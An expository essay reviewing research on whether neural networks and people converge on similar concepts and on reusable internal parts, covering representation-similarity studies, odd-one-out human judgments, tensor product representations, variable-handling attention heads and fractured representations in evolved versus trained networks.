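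Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways large networks can look similar by chance. Some measures give higher scores to vectors with more entries, even random ones. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recorded the resulting scores. If shuffled pairs rarely exceed 0.4 and the real pairs score 0.5, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

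The correction greatly changed the results on measures that compare all the similarities at once. On one, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85, but the distances to those neighbours differed between networks. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

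Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argued that even this agreement is coarse. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 pictures, and two networks may share a nearest neighbour in so small a collection because it contains nothing closer. With a million varied pictures, a vision network might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pairing of a vision network with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between vision and language stayed stable only if the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, at 1% of its size.

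Longer, more detailed captions stopped helping after 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision networks. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones that did better on reasoning tests were no more similar to vision networks than the older trend would suggest, and often less.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what to measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the shortest set of links that connects every item in a collection. More capable networks increasingly agreed on which items to link, but much less on the lengths of the links. The paper presents this as evidence that networks share large-scale structure as well as neighbours. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an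 item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeated the earlier test of neighbours. It also found that the correction for chance matches could remove a real trend, and it treats large-scale convergence as an open question.

Shi and colleagues say the collapse in larger collections happens at least partly because ten neighbours out of millions cover a much shorter distance than ten out of a thousand. This is compatible with networks agreeing on broad categories and disagreeing on fine distinctions. That is only modest support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because edge cases often depend on fine distinctions.

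### Asking people for the odd one out

These studies compared machines with one another. To compare a machine with people, researchers need to know how people organise concepts, which they usually infer from similarity judgments. Ratings from 1 to 10 are hard to compare between people because one person's 7 may be another's 5, so psychologists often show people three objects and ask which is the odd one out.

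The largest collection of this kind contains 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program turns these judgments into dimensions. The program gives each object a list of numbers, predicts that people will group together the two objects in each trio with the most similar lists, and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. It doesn't allow negative numbers, and it sets as many as possible to zero, so that each dimension applies to only some objects and people can interpret it. The judgments cover less than half a percent of the billion or so possible trios, and the program uses the dimensions to predict the rest.

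Studdiford and colleagues asked 77 language models, 35,000 times each, which of two objects was more similar to a third, and compared the answers with human data. The strongest predictors of agreement with people included instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and the width of the attention heads, which pass information between words. Total model size and also training on pictures made little difference.

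Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, used words instead of objects. They took whichever of two words had a vector closer to the target word's inside the model as the model's choice, and compared it with the majority choice of at least 17 people. The best of the 32 models agreed with the majority 82% of the time, as often as the average person did. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people choose "meow", but every model without instruction tuning put "rat" closer.

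Small models' vectors matched people's answers about as well as large models' vectors did, but small models did worse when asked directly. One small model's vectors matched people's answers 80% of the time, while the answers it gave matched only 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Human-like similarities inside a network therefore don't guarantee that the network uses them. The vectors also gave little indication of which questions people disagreed on.

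Agreement was lower when Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested a text-only model on people's odd-one-out choices among pictures. They gave the model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and took the vector it would use to predict "moon". These vectors predicted 52.4% of people's choices, compared with 43.5% for an older kind of word vector and 33% for guessing. They more closely matched people's ratings of how similar two words are, with a correlation of 0.78. Xu and colleagues also found that the more accurate of their 67 models organised concepts in similar ways, while the weaker ones differed from one another, much as Huh and colleagues had found for vision.

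Models can also match people's individual judgments better than they match the pattern those judgments form. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental each one was. The models' average ratings matched people's fairly well, but the models matched people less well on which sentences had similar ratings across the questions, particularly for idioms and Gen Z slang, and larger models were no better. This evidence comes only from ratings, so it doesn't show how the models represented the sentences internally.

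### Typical birds and efficient categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychological data and grouped the items by their vectors in more than 40 language models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' groups matched the human categories at about 0.55.

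The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so one might expect the vector for "robin" to be closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The best results came from older and smaller models, including BERT, which reached 0.38.

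Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in priorities. They give every way of grouping items a cost:

cost = complexity + spread

Complexity is how much you learn about an item's identity from knowing its group. Picking out one of eight animals takes 3 bits of information. Naming the animal's group supplies 1 of those bits if there are two groups of four, and 2 if there are four groups of two. Spread is how far the items in a group are from its centre. Small groups have less spread but more complexity, so a good system has to balance the two. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories on a combined measure of complexity and spread, where lower is better. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information efficiently but lose nuance, while people keep less tidy categories that may be better for flexible reasoning.

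The typicality result is a real problem for the claim that language models have concepts organised like ours, because typicality affects much of what people do with categories. However, the test relied on a single comparison between two vectors, and a model could represent typicality in some other way. The compression result is less convincing because the researchers formed the models' groups using a procedure designed to minimise spread. It isn't surprising that those groups scored better on the compression measure than categories people developed for other purposes.

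### Matching distances without matching dimensions

A machine and a person could agree perfectly about how similar things are and still use different components. Suppose a person represents animals by size and friendliness, and a machine uses the same representation rotated by 45 degrees. The machine's first number is then size minus friendliness, divided by √2, and its second is size plus friendliness, divided by √2.

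| Animal | Person (size, friendliness) | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bear | (4, 1) | (2.12, 3.54) |
| Rat | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Puppy | (1, 5) | (−2.83, 4.24) |

Every number has changed, but the distances are the same. In both versions, the bear is 3 from the rat, the rat is 4 from the puppy, and the bear is 5 from the puppy. The person and the machine will therefore both pick the puppy as the odd one out, and their answers will also match for any other three animals. Yet the machine has no dimension for size or for friendliness. Its first dimension, which has no English name, is how far an animal's size exceeds its friendliness.

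The difference can affect what each of them learns next. Suppose we tell both that the bear needs a special permit and the other two animals don't. If they prefer rules that use one dimension, the person may conclude that animals larger than 2.5 need a permit, while the machine may conclude that animals with a first number above 1 need one. A very large and very friendly dog at (5, 5) needs a permit under the person's rule but not under the machine's, because its first number is 0. But if both generalise from similarity alone, they will agree about the dog too.

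Most of the evidence for convergence would look the same after such a rotation. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are close together. Studdiford and colleagues rotated the model's space to fit the human one as well as possible before comparing them, so the machine in the example would get a perfect score. The proof by Huh and colleagues concerns only inner products, which rotation doesn't change either. For the bear and the puppy, the inner product is 4 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 9 before the rotation and −6 + 15 = 9 after it. So even in their idealised world, two learners could end up with the same similarities but different components.

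The program that derives dimensions from odd-one-out judgments does produce a particular set of dimensions. It would rule out the machine's version of the puppy, for example, because of the negative number. But this result comes partly from the researchers' requirement that dimensions be positive and easy to interpret, and the dimensions people's brains use may not meet that requirement.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared the dimensions that people and vision networks use to represent objects. Many of the networks' dimensions were easy to interpret and seemed to match human ones. However, people relied mainly on what objects are and mean, while the networks relied much more on how they look. On closer comparison, the networks' dimensions only approximated the human ones and were less consistent. This comparison is more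 relevant to components than any overall similarity score, and it suggests that networks can reach roughly human judgments in a different way.

### Concepts found in the world or copied from people

Where language models organise concepts as people do, they may have learned to do so from human writing. English has a word for dogs but no word for things that are either dogs or left-handed gloves, so any system that predicts English well has to treat dogs as a category. Xu and colleagues stress that their models developed human-like concepts without any contact with the physical world, but the people who wrote the text had that contact, and the models could have picked up the concepts from their writing.

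Several findings fit this explanation. Linhardt and colleagues contrast language models, which perform well, with vision networks, which show limited agreement with people. Huh and colleagues found that vision networks trained with captions resembled language models more than other vision networks did, and that they lost some of this similarity when further trained to classify pictures. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared two early ChatGPT models with people on 4,442 words. The models matched people well on dimensions that don't depend on the senses or movement, and less well on those that do, as one would expect if they had learned only what writing conveys.

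Pictures don't entirely avoid the problem, because people decide what to photograph and which photos to post online. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would explain the broad agreement between vision and language. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make AI look more human than intelligence in general has to be.

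*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of various sizes and attributes what convergence it found to shared architecture and data, not to a common model of reality. Untrained networks, with random connections, were more similar to one another than trained ones. Trained models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

The best evidence that capable learners end up with similar parts comes from learners that had no text. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occurred together in a set of small photographs, and the result resembled the way people perceive colours. Language models produced a similar arrangement. Cannell's stripe filter example is also hard to explain as copying. But the photographs in the colour study already reflected something about human vision, because cameras record red, green and blue to roughly match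 the colours human eyes respond to.

Copying may be as good as discovery if the only goal is for a language model to share our concepts. But the difference matters for predicting what other systems will do. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, an AI that learned from its own experiments, with little human data, should still develop most of our concepts, whereas it might not if models copy their concepts from us. Copying would also provide less guidance in situations that people have never written about, such as those Sotala worried about when he imagined an AI discovering new physics.

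*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closer to the right kind of test. It studies world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen in an environment, and proposes that any two that predict the same environment well enough will come to represent it in the same way. The experiments partly support this, although a network's architecture limits how far it converges. They suggest that learning the same environment can lead different networks to a shared structure, but they don't show that a person who learned that environment would arrive at the same structure.

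## Whether neural networks build their representations from reusable parts

Researchers can learn little about the internal structure of a network's vectors from similarity scores. To find out whether a network has constituents, they first need an idea of what a constituent would look like in a list of numbers.

Representing a sentence as the sum of its words' vectors discards word order. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (0, 3) and "chase" is (1, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are both (3, 5), so a network that used this code wouldn't represent who was chasing whom. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call it the binding problem, because the network has to bind each element to its position.

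A network could avoid the problem by using one vector for cats as subject and an unrelated one for cats as object, but it would then need 200,000 vectors to represent 10,000 words in 20 positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn found the same drawback in feature sets.

### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a better solution in 1990. His tensor product representations distinguish fillers, which are the elements of a structure, from roles, which are the positions they occupy. Each filler and each role has a vector. A filler is bound to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers called the tensor product, written ⊗. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

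A small example can leave out the verb and use two roles, with (1, 1) for the chaser and (1, −1) for the chased.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ chaser | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| dogs ⊗ chased | (0, 0) | (3, −3) |
| **Cats chase dogs** (sum) | (2, 2) | (4, −2) |
| dogs ⊗ chaser | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| cats ⊗ chased | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| **Dogs chase cats** (sum) | (2, −2) | (4, 2) |

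The two sentences now have different codes, and anyone who knows the role vectors can recover the fillers. To find the chaser in "cats chase dogs", we multiply each row by (1, 1), entry by entry, add the results and halve the sum. The top row gives (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 and the bottom row gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, so the chaser is (2, 1), which is "cats". Doing the same with (1, −1) gives (0, 3), which is "dogs".

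This works because the two role vectors are at right angles, so the unwanted filler cancels out. A similar procedure recovers the fillers exactly when no role vector is a combination of the others, and it often comes close even when one is. Exact recovery with a third role for the verb would therefore need role vectors with at least three entries.

The full formula allows for the fact that a network's own vectors may have a different size and orientation:

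representation = W(sum of filler ⊗ role) + b

W turns the grid into a vector of the required length and may stretch or rotate it, and b shifts the result by a fixed amount. Afterwards the individual numbers may look meaningless, but a later part of the network can easily undo the change.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues objected that tensor products don't preserve the identity of the original elements. In the example, no row or column of the summed grid is the vector for "cats", yet a general procedure can recover that vector exactly, so the representation has constituents in van Gelder's sense. Smolensky described how to design a network that uses these representations, but it was still unknown whether ordinary networks would learn anything similar.

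### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to use them. Smolensky was one of the researchers. Their method, DISCOVER, is easiest to follow in a small network that reverses lists of letters. The first half of the network turns a list such as Q M Z into a vector, and the second half turns the vector into Z M Q. The researchers:

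1. chose a set of roles, such as "first letter" and "second letter";
2. adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula came as close as possible to the vectors the network produced;
3. gave the formula's vectors to the second half of the network, in place of the real ones, and counted how often it still produced the right list.

The formula is restrictive, so a good result isn't guaranteed. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, changing the third letter from Z to U must shift the vector by the same amount whatever the other letters are.

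When the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends, the replacement worked at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Roles that counted only from the right worked nearly as well, but roles that counted only from the left did badly, as one might expect in a network that has to start its answer from the right. Giving every letter the same role also failed. But a single role worked fairly well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, so the method doesn't always find that a network encodes order.

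The researchers then tested seven language models. They guessed that the vector for a full stop would summarise the sentence before it, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. The network also worked well with the formula's vectors, and on sentences with varied grammar it often did better with them than with the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and inspect, it reconstructed 71% of sentences perfectly from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues think the model's vectors have the structure only approximately, and that the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, but the language model may not use its vectors in the same way as the network trained to read them.

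They addressed this by replacing the vectors inside GPT-OSS itself while it worked on problems from four domains:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3;
- logic, where it had to choose the conclusion that followed from two premises;
- computer code, where it had to predict the output of a short program;
- language, where it had to put a sentence into the passive or the present tense, or turn it into a question.

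The model kept its own vectors for the instructions and worked examples, which were always the same. The formula supplied every other vector for the input, in all 25 layers. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest average drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

This is impressive because a fairly simple equation replaced everything the model had computed about the problem. However, the score measures only how many answers were correct, not whether the model still made the same mistakes. GPT-OSS normally got only 76% of the logic problems right, so it could get a similar score while making different errors. The researchers also don't claim that the model multiplies fillers by roles. They compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow.

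### Moving a word from one role to another

Because a tensor product representation is a sum, one can edit it by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS sentences like "The economists stopped the polite tourists". They subtracted the code for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added the code for "polite" describing the subject. The model should then behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to change the tense, it did so 98.0% of the time. Moving a relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, and moving a phrase such as "near the actor" worked 89.2% of the time.

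The researchers could also change a filler without changing its role. Replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

The researchers could usually replace a word by editing only its vector, but they also had to edit other words' vectors to move a word to a new role. Information about which word is present therefore seems to be fairly local, while information about structure is spread across the sentence.

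These edits might have changed only a word's place in the line, and not its grammatical role. To check, the researchers compared two changes:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

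Both move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but they involve different grammatical roles. If the model tracked only word position, an edit designed for one sentence should work on the other. In the present-tense task, the edits worked every time on the sentences they were meant for and never on the others. The contrast was weaker for some sentences with relative clauses, where the adjective moved towards the front. There, the right edits succeeded at least 98% of the time, but the wrong ones succeeded 39% and 61% of the time. So the model represents grammatical roles, but apparently not entirely separately from word order.

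### Pairs that the equation had never met

A close fit doesn't prove that a network combines fillers and roles systematically. The formula has so many adjustable numbers that it can, in effect, learn a separate code for each pair. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial network in which they assigned each pair an unrelated random vector. DISCOVER fitted the network well, even though the network had no reusable parts.

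They therefore kept certain pairs out of the data they used to fit the formula. For example, they might fit it to lists with C in other positions but never third, then test whether it could produce the code for a list with C third. It should succeed only if the network encodes C in third place by combining its code for C with its code for third place. The artificial network with unrelated vectors failed this test completely.

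Evans had proposed a similar test for speakers of his toy language. Russin and colleagues note that one could also, in principle, examine the speaker's internal states. DISCOVER applies Evans's idea to those internal states.

The researchers compared the results with an informed guess. Someone who knows which three letters are left over, but not where they go, has a one in six chance of placing them all correctly. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!. Almost all the networks scored well above this. In preliminary runs on GPT-OSS with two unfamiliar pairs, where guessing would give 50%, the formula scored between 94% and 100% on the logic, code and language tasks. It scored 43% on arithmetic, which was also the exception in the final test. GPT-OSS may encode numbers and their positions less separately than words and their positions.

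This is the best evidence in the study for reusable constituents, but it has two limits. The pairs were new only to the formula, so the test doesn't show how the language model would handle a word in a position that was new to the model. The researchers also fitted a separate formula for each task. They showed that "gardener" contributes consistently to sentences within the passive task, but not that it makes the same contribution when the model forms questions, though a human concept is supposed to be reusable in both.

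### Where the roles came from

McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves, using what they knew about each domain. The language roles were grammatical, such as "subject noun", and the logic roles included "adjective in the second premise". They compared five sets of roles for GPT-OSS. The table shows what each set implies about the vector for "helped" in "The spy helped the poet".

| Roles | Assumed contents of the vector for "helped" |
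|---|---|
| None | the, spy and helped, in no order |
| Position, own word only | helped, as the third word so far |
| Position, all words so far | the, spy and helped, each with its position from both ends |
| Task-specific, own word only | helped, as the verb |
| Task-specific, all words so far | the, spy and helped, each with its grammatical role and its relation to the verb |

The last set gave the best results on all six tasks, though position did almost as well on the language tasks. In five of the six, it also had more roles than the next-best set, which made it easier for the formula to fit. The number of roles can't fully explain the results, because on the logic problems the last set did best with 1,772 roles, while the next-best set had 1,956. In the experiments with letters, a set of 21 roles also did better than one of 729.

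The comparison could also go against the researchers' expectations. In the experiment with full stops, they were surprised that position fitted better than grammar.

But people had devised every set of roles being compared. A good fit shows that human roles are one adequate description of the network's vectors, and there may be others. The grid for "cats chase dogs" had the rows (2, 2) and (4, −2). The same grid results from binding (2, 4), the sum of the two animals' vectors, to the role (1, 0), and binding (2, −2), the chaser minus the chased, to the role (0, 1). A grammarian would not recognise these parts, but any edit that works under one description works under the other. The rotated dimensions raised the same problem.

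McCoy and colleagues also acknowledge that a set of roles may succeed even if it makes distinctions that the network ignores, since the formula can give two roles the same vector. They wanted to know whether networks use tensor products at all, and left it to others to find out exactly which ones. The method also can't distinguish tensor products from the other main schemes for storing structures in vectors, because the formula can imitate those too.

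The same flexibility may explain why several older methods for studying networks work. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang (2026) derives four of them from tensor products. One is word arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". Another is copying activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Zhang's tensor-product versions of the methods performed about as well as the originals. This makes the hypothesis more attractive, although the methods could agree because they all assume simple additive structure.

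### Attention heads that handle variables

DISCOVER describes how a network stores a structure but not how it uses one. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Meta's Llama3-70B processes patterns. They used a puzzle from earlier psychology research on rule learning in seven-month-old infants. The model sees two examples of a pattern, such as "cup lamp cup" and "rain desk rain", and has to complete a third, "shoe moon …". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "shoe". If it were ABB, the answer would be "moon". The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

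Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads:

- In the early layers, some heads compare the words in each example and label the last one A or B, depending on which earlier word it matches.
- In the middle layers, others use the sequence of labels to predict that the next item will be, say, an A.
- In the later layers, a third group looks up which word is A in the current example and produces it.

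The evidence for the labels comes from an experiment with pairs of prompts. For instance, one prompt gives the example "cup lamp cup" and ends with "shoe moon", while another gives the example "lamp cup cup" and ends with "moon shoe". In both, the last word of the example is "cup" and the right answer is "shoe", but "cup" plays the part of A in the first prompt and B in the second. The researchers copied the output of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. Copying a head that carried only the word should change nothing, whereas copying one that carried the label should make the model start to follow the ABB pattern and favour "moon". A fairly small number of heads had the second effect.

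When the researchers disabled the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all the other heads in the same layers to do as much damage.

These labels work much like the variables in "P and Q, therefore P", which can stand for any statement. But they aren't perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs retain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The similarity leads them to think the brain may also process symbols only approximately. If it does, labels that retain some information about the words would be more human-like than perfectly abstract ones.

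### When networks develop variables and when they don't

Yang and colleagues wondered how much these mechanisms depended on the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Li and Webb (2026) answered this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on similar puzzles. They averaged each network's internal activity over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, then swapped one average for the other while the network was solving a puzzle. If the network relied on an abstract variable, the swap should change its answer to the one the other rule would give.

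The training data mattered much more than the network's design. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the answer never flipped when the network first became accurate. With 100 words it flipped 5% of the time, and with 500 or more it flipped nearly every time. Adding rules had a similar effect. With 100 words, going from two rules to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. Even a plain network without attention heads reached 100%, so this kind of structure doesn't require attention, though the transformer learned about twice as fast.

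Some networks did not develop variables. In one experiment, Li and Webb trained networks on puzzles in which some words only ever played the part of A and others only ever played B. When this was true of every word, a network could solve the puzzles by memorising each word's part. These networks were almost perfect on new puzzles of the same kind, but their answers hardly ever flipped. When Li and Webb reversed the words' parts, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed. Those with a much larger vocabulary coped, presumably because memorising so many words was no longer the easier option.

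This qualifies the idea that systematic behaviour requires constituents. A network without them can still behave systematically as long as new problems resemble the old ones, and it differs from a network with them only when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar role. Some of the networks also acquired variables long after they became accurate, so two networks with the same score could be working in different ways.

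The small networks had heads that labelled the words, as Llama3-70B did, but lacked its two later groups of heads. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of a vector. When the rule was ABA, they rotated them, which moved the correct word to where the network read its answer. Networks can therefore apply the same rule to the same variables through different mechanisms.

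### Teaching a network to be systematic

In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried to show that an ordinary network could become systematic through practice. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues describe the method in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). The network practised on a series of small invented languages, whose words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them, such as repeating a circle three times. For each language, it received some phrases with their translations into circles and had to translate new ones. Because the words' meanings changed from one language to the next, it couldn't just memorise them and had to get better at working them out from examples and combining them. Lake and Baroni reported that the network equalled or exceeded people at this task, and presented the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

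Woydt and colleagues re-examined the trained network and were not persuaded. They first compared the 200 languages used to check the network with the 100,000 used to train it. When they ignored which word stood for which colour or operation, 179 of the 200 had a combination of operations that had already appeared in training. The network could therefore have memorised the combinations and learned only to match words to them, although the overlap does not show that it did.

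They then asked the network each question ten times. In the three languages where it did worst, it answered correctly only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the language with the 41% score, "gazzer" meant three times and "fep" meant twice. Several examples showed what "gazzer" did, but "fep" appeared in only one, where a colour followed by "gazzer fep" produced six circles. Since "gazzer" makes three circles, "fep" must double them, but the network often treated "fep" as also meaning three times. In another language, it usually grouped the words in a phrase one way but sometimes grouped them differently in phrases with the same structure.

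The confusion between "fep" and "gazzer" is a real failure to use a part consistently. However, Woydt and colleagues picked out the languages where the network did worst, and some of the phrases were ambiguous. They argue that a compositional reasoner would have avoided such errors, but human answers to the same questions would be a better standard, since people given one indirect example of "fep" might also get it wrong. Their point about how the network answers is stronger. The network has to respond in one go and can't check its guess about "fep" against the example, whereas a person can look back and notice that three times three isn't six. They see more promise in models trained to reason in several steps.

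### What a test score can reveal about the inside

Vegner and colleagues set out three cases that help with such disputes.

In one, the system succeeds on a task that doesn't require systematicity, so its success isn't evidence about its representations. An example is SCAN, an earlier test by Lake and Baroni, in which a network translates commands like "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into a series of actions. In one version, the researchers withheld 98% of the commands from training, but every simple command in the test still appeared about eight times in the training data, usually as part of a longer one. Others later found that simple tricks were enough to do well on SCAN. If Woydt and colleagues are right about memorisation, the invented languages are also examples, as are Li and Webb's puzzles in which each word always played the same part.

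In another case, the system succeeds on a task that does require systematicity. The philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished levels of difficulty that help identify such tasks. At the easiest level, familiar words appear in new combinations but in positions they have occupied before. At the hardest, they appear in positions they have never occupied, including inside embedded clauses, and Hadley thought that people can manage this. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer from success at the hardest level that the system has structured representations. Vegner and colleagues consider such success good evidence but would still want to examine the system's internal workings. Yang and colleagues tested their model with random words, which made word associations useless, and then found the attention heads that handled the variables.

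A system that fails a fair test may have no systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them, perhaps because another part of the system interferes. So the errors with "fep" don't prove that Lake and Baroni's network has no constituents.

McCoy and colleagues found constituents in nearly every network they examined, yet networks have a long record of failing when familiar words appear in new positions. In one study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop orderly codes only for the combinations they meet in training. They illustrate this with the word arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". In the older system that made it famous, each word had its own vector, and training arranged the vectors in an orderly way. If "queen" had never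 appeared in the training text, training would not have put its vector in the right place.

If that is what happens in language models, their representations have less reusable parts than ours are supposed to have. A model trained on most of the internet will have encountered nearly every common word in nearly every position, so the limitation would rarely show except with rare words and unusual constructions.

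### How far this settles the need for constituents

This research supports the view that systematic reasoning needs constituents. Llama3-70B and Li and Webb's networks developed variables that nobody had built into them. In Li and Webb's experiments, the networks that relied on memorised associations failed when words changed roles. These results fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that a network either lacks constituents and isn't systematic, or has them and is a symbol system.

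McCoy and colleagues think networks come close to being symbol systems without quite becoming them, a position Smolensky calls limitivism. Their edits to GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3% of the time, whereas similar edits to a true symbol system would always succeed. The difference may be noise, or it may help networks handle the parts of language that don't follow neat rules. Either way, it is too early to say that constituents are strictly necessary. The experiments cover short lists, simple puzzles and sentences built from templates, all of which a short conventional program could handle perfectly. Much everyday reasoning isn't like that, and nobody has shown that models use the same mechanisms for it. The language models had also learned from human text and code, which may be why they developed such structure.

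There is less support for the further claim that a machine's parts must resemble ours. The fillers in these experiments were words, numbers and letters, which the models took from human writing, and the researchers supplied the roles. The puzzle about A and B comes nearest to a shared part, since infants also seem to detect the pattern, but "same as the first word" is a very abstract part. None of the experiments examined what a filler is made of. In the worked example, (2, 1) stood for "cats", but the binding, editing and reading out would have worked the same way with nearly any other pair of numbers. The numbers could represent features that a person would recognise in a cat or statistics that nobody has named.

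## Whether different internal parts can produce the same competence

Machines that people design can produce the same answers using different parts, as Marr's cash registers illustrate. Neural networks acquire their parts through training, and it is harder to know how much two networks can differ inside while giving the same answers, or whether the difference matters. The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to examine completely.

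### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running a network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's outputs within the frame.

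Each neuron inside the network produces one number per pixel, so the researchers made a picture of each neuron's behaviour by colouring the pixels according to that number. These pictures show how the network builds up the skull, layer by layer.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then altered the parents' networks slightly, sometimes adding neurons, to produce the next batch. The search had no set target. Symmetrical pictures appeared between the 20th and 36th rounds, then something like a face, and later the skull.

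The second network had the same arrangement of neurons but started with random weights. The researchers trained it to match the colour that the first network produced for each pixel. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The second network learned to draw a skull that looks exactly the same.

The evolved network is orderly inside, with only 24 distinct neuron pictures. These become symmetrical early on and mostly stay that way. Some neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's neuron pictures are a patchwork, with many fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. The two halves of the face don't seem to match until the final output, after 12 layers of processing.

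A single neuron can make a whole picture symmetrical. Suppose it turns the horizontal coordinate x, measured from the centre, into e^(−x²), so its output is 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If the later neurons get their horizontal information only from this one, the two sides of the picture must match, and changing any later weight changes both sides together. A network can also draw a symmetrical face by fitting each half separately, but then changing one weight may alter only one half.

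Kumar and colleagues tested this by varying one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions, which almost always broke the symmetry. The researchers chose which examples to print but published the full set. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder pictures and when they trained networks with a more common type of neuron.

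### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, counting would be fractured if the network used one mechanism for bricks and another for apples, and entangled if the kind of object affected the total. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each ability and keeps different abilities independent.

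They compare a fractured network to a badly written program in which someone has pasted the same calculation into many files. The program may work perfectly, but a programmer who improves one copy leaves the others as they were. Similarly, a network that does arithmetic separately for calculus and physics might learn a better method for one without improving at the other.

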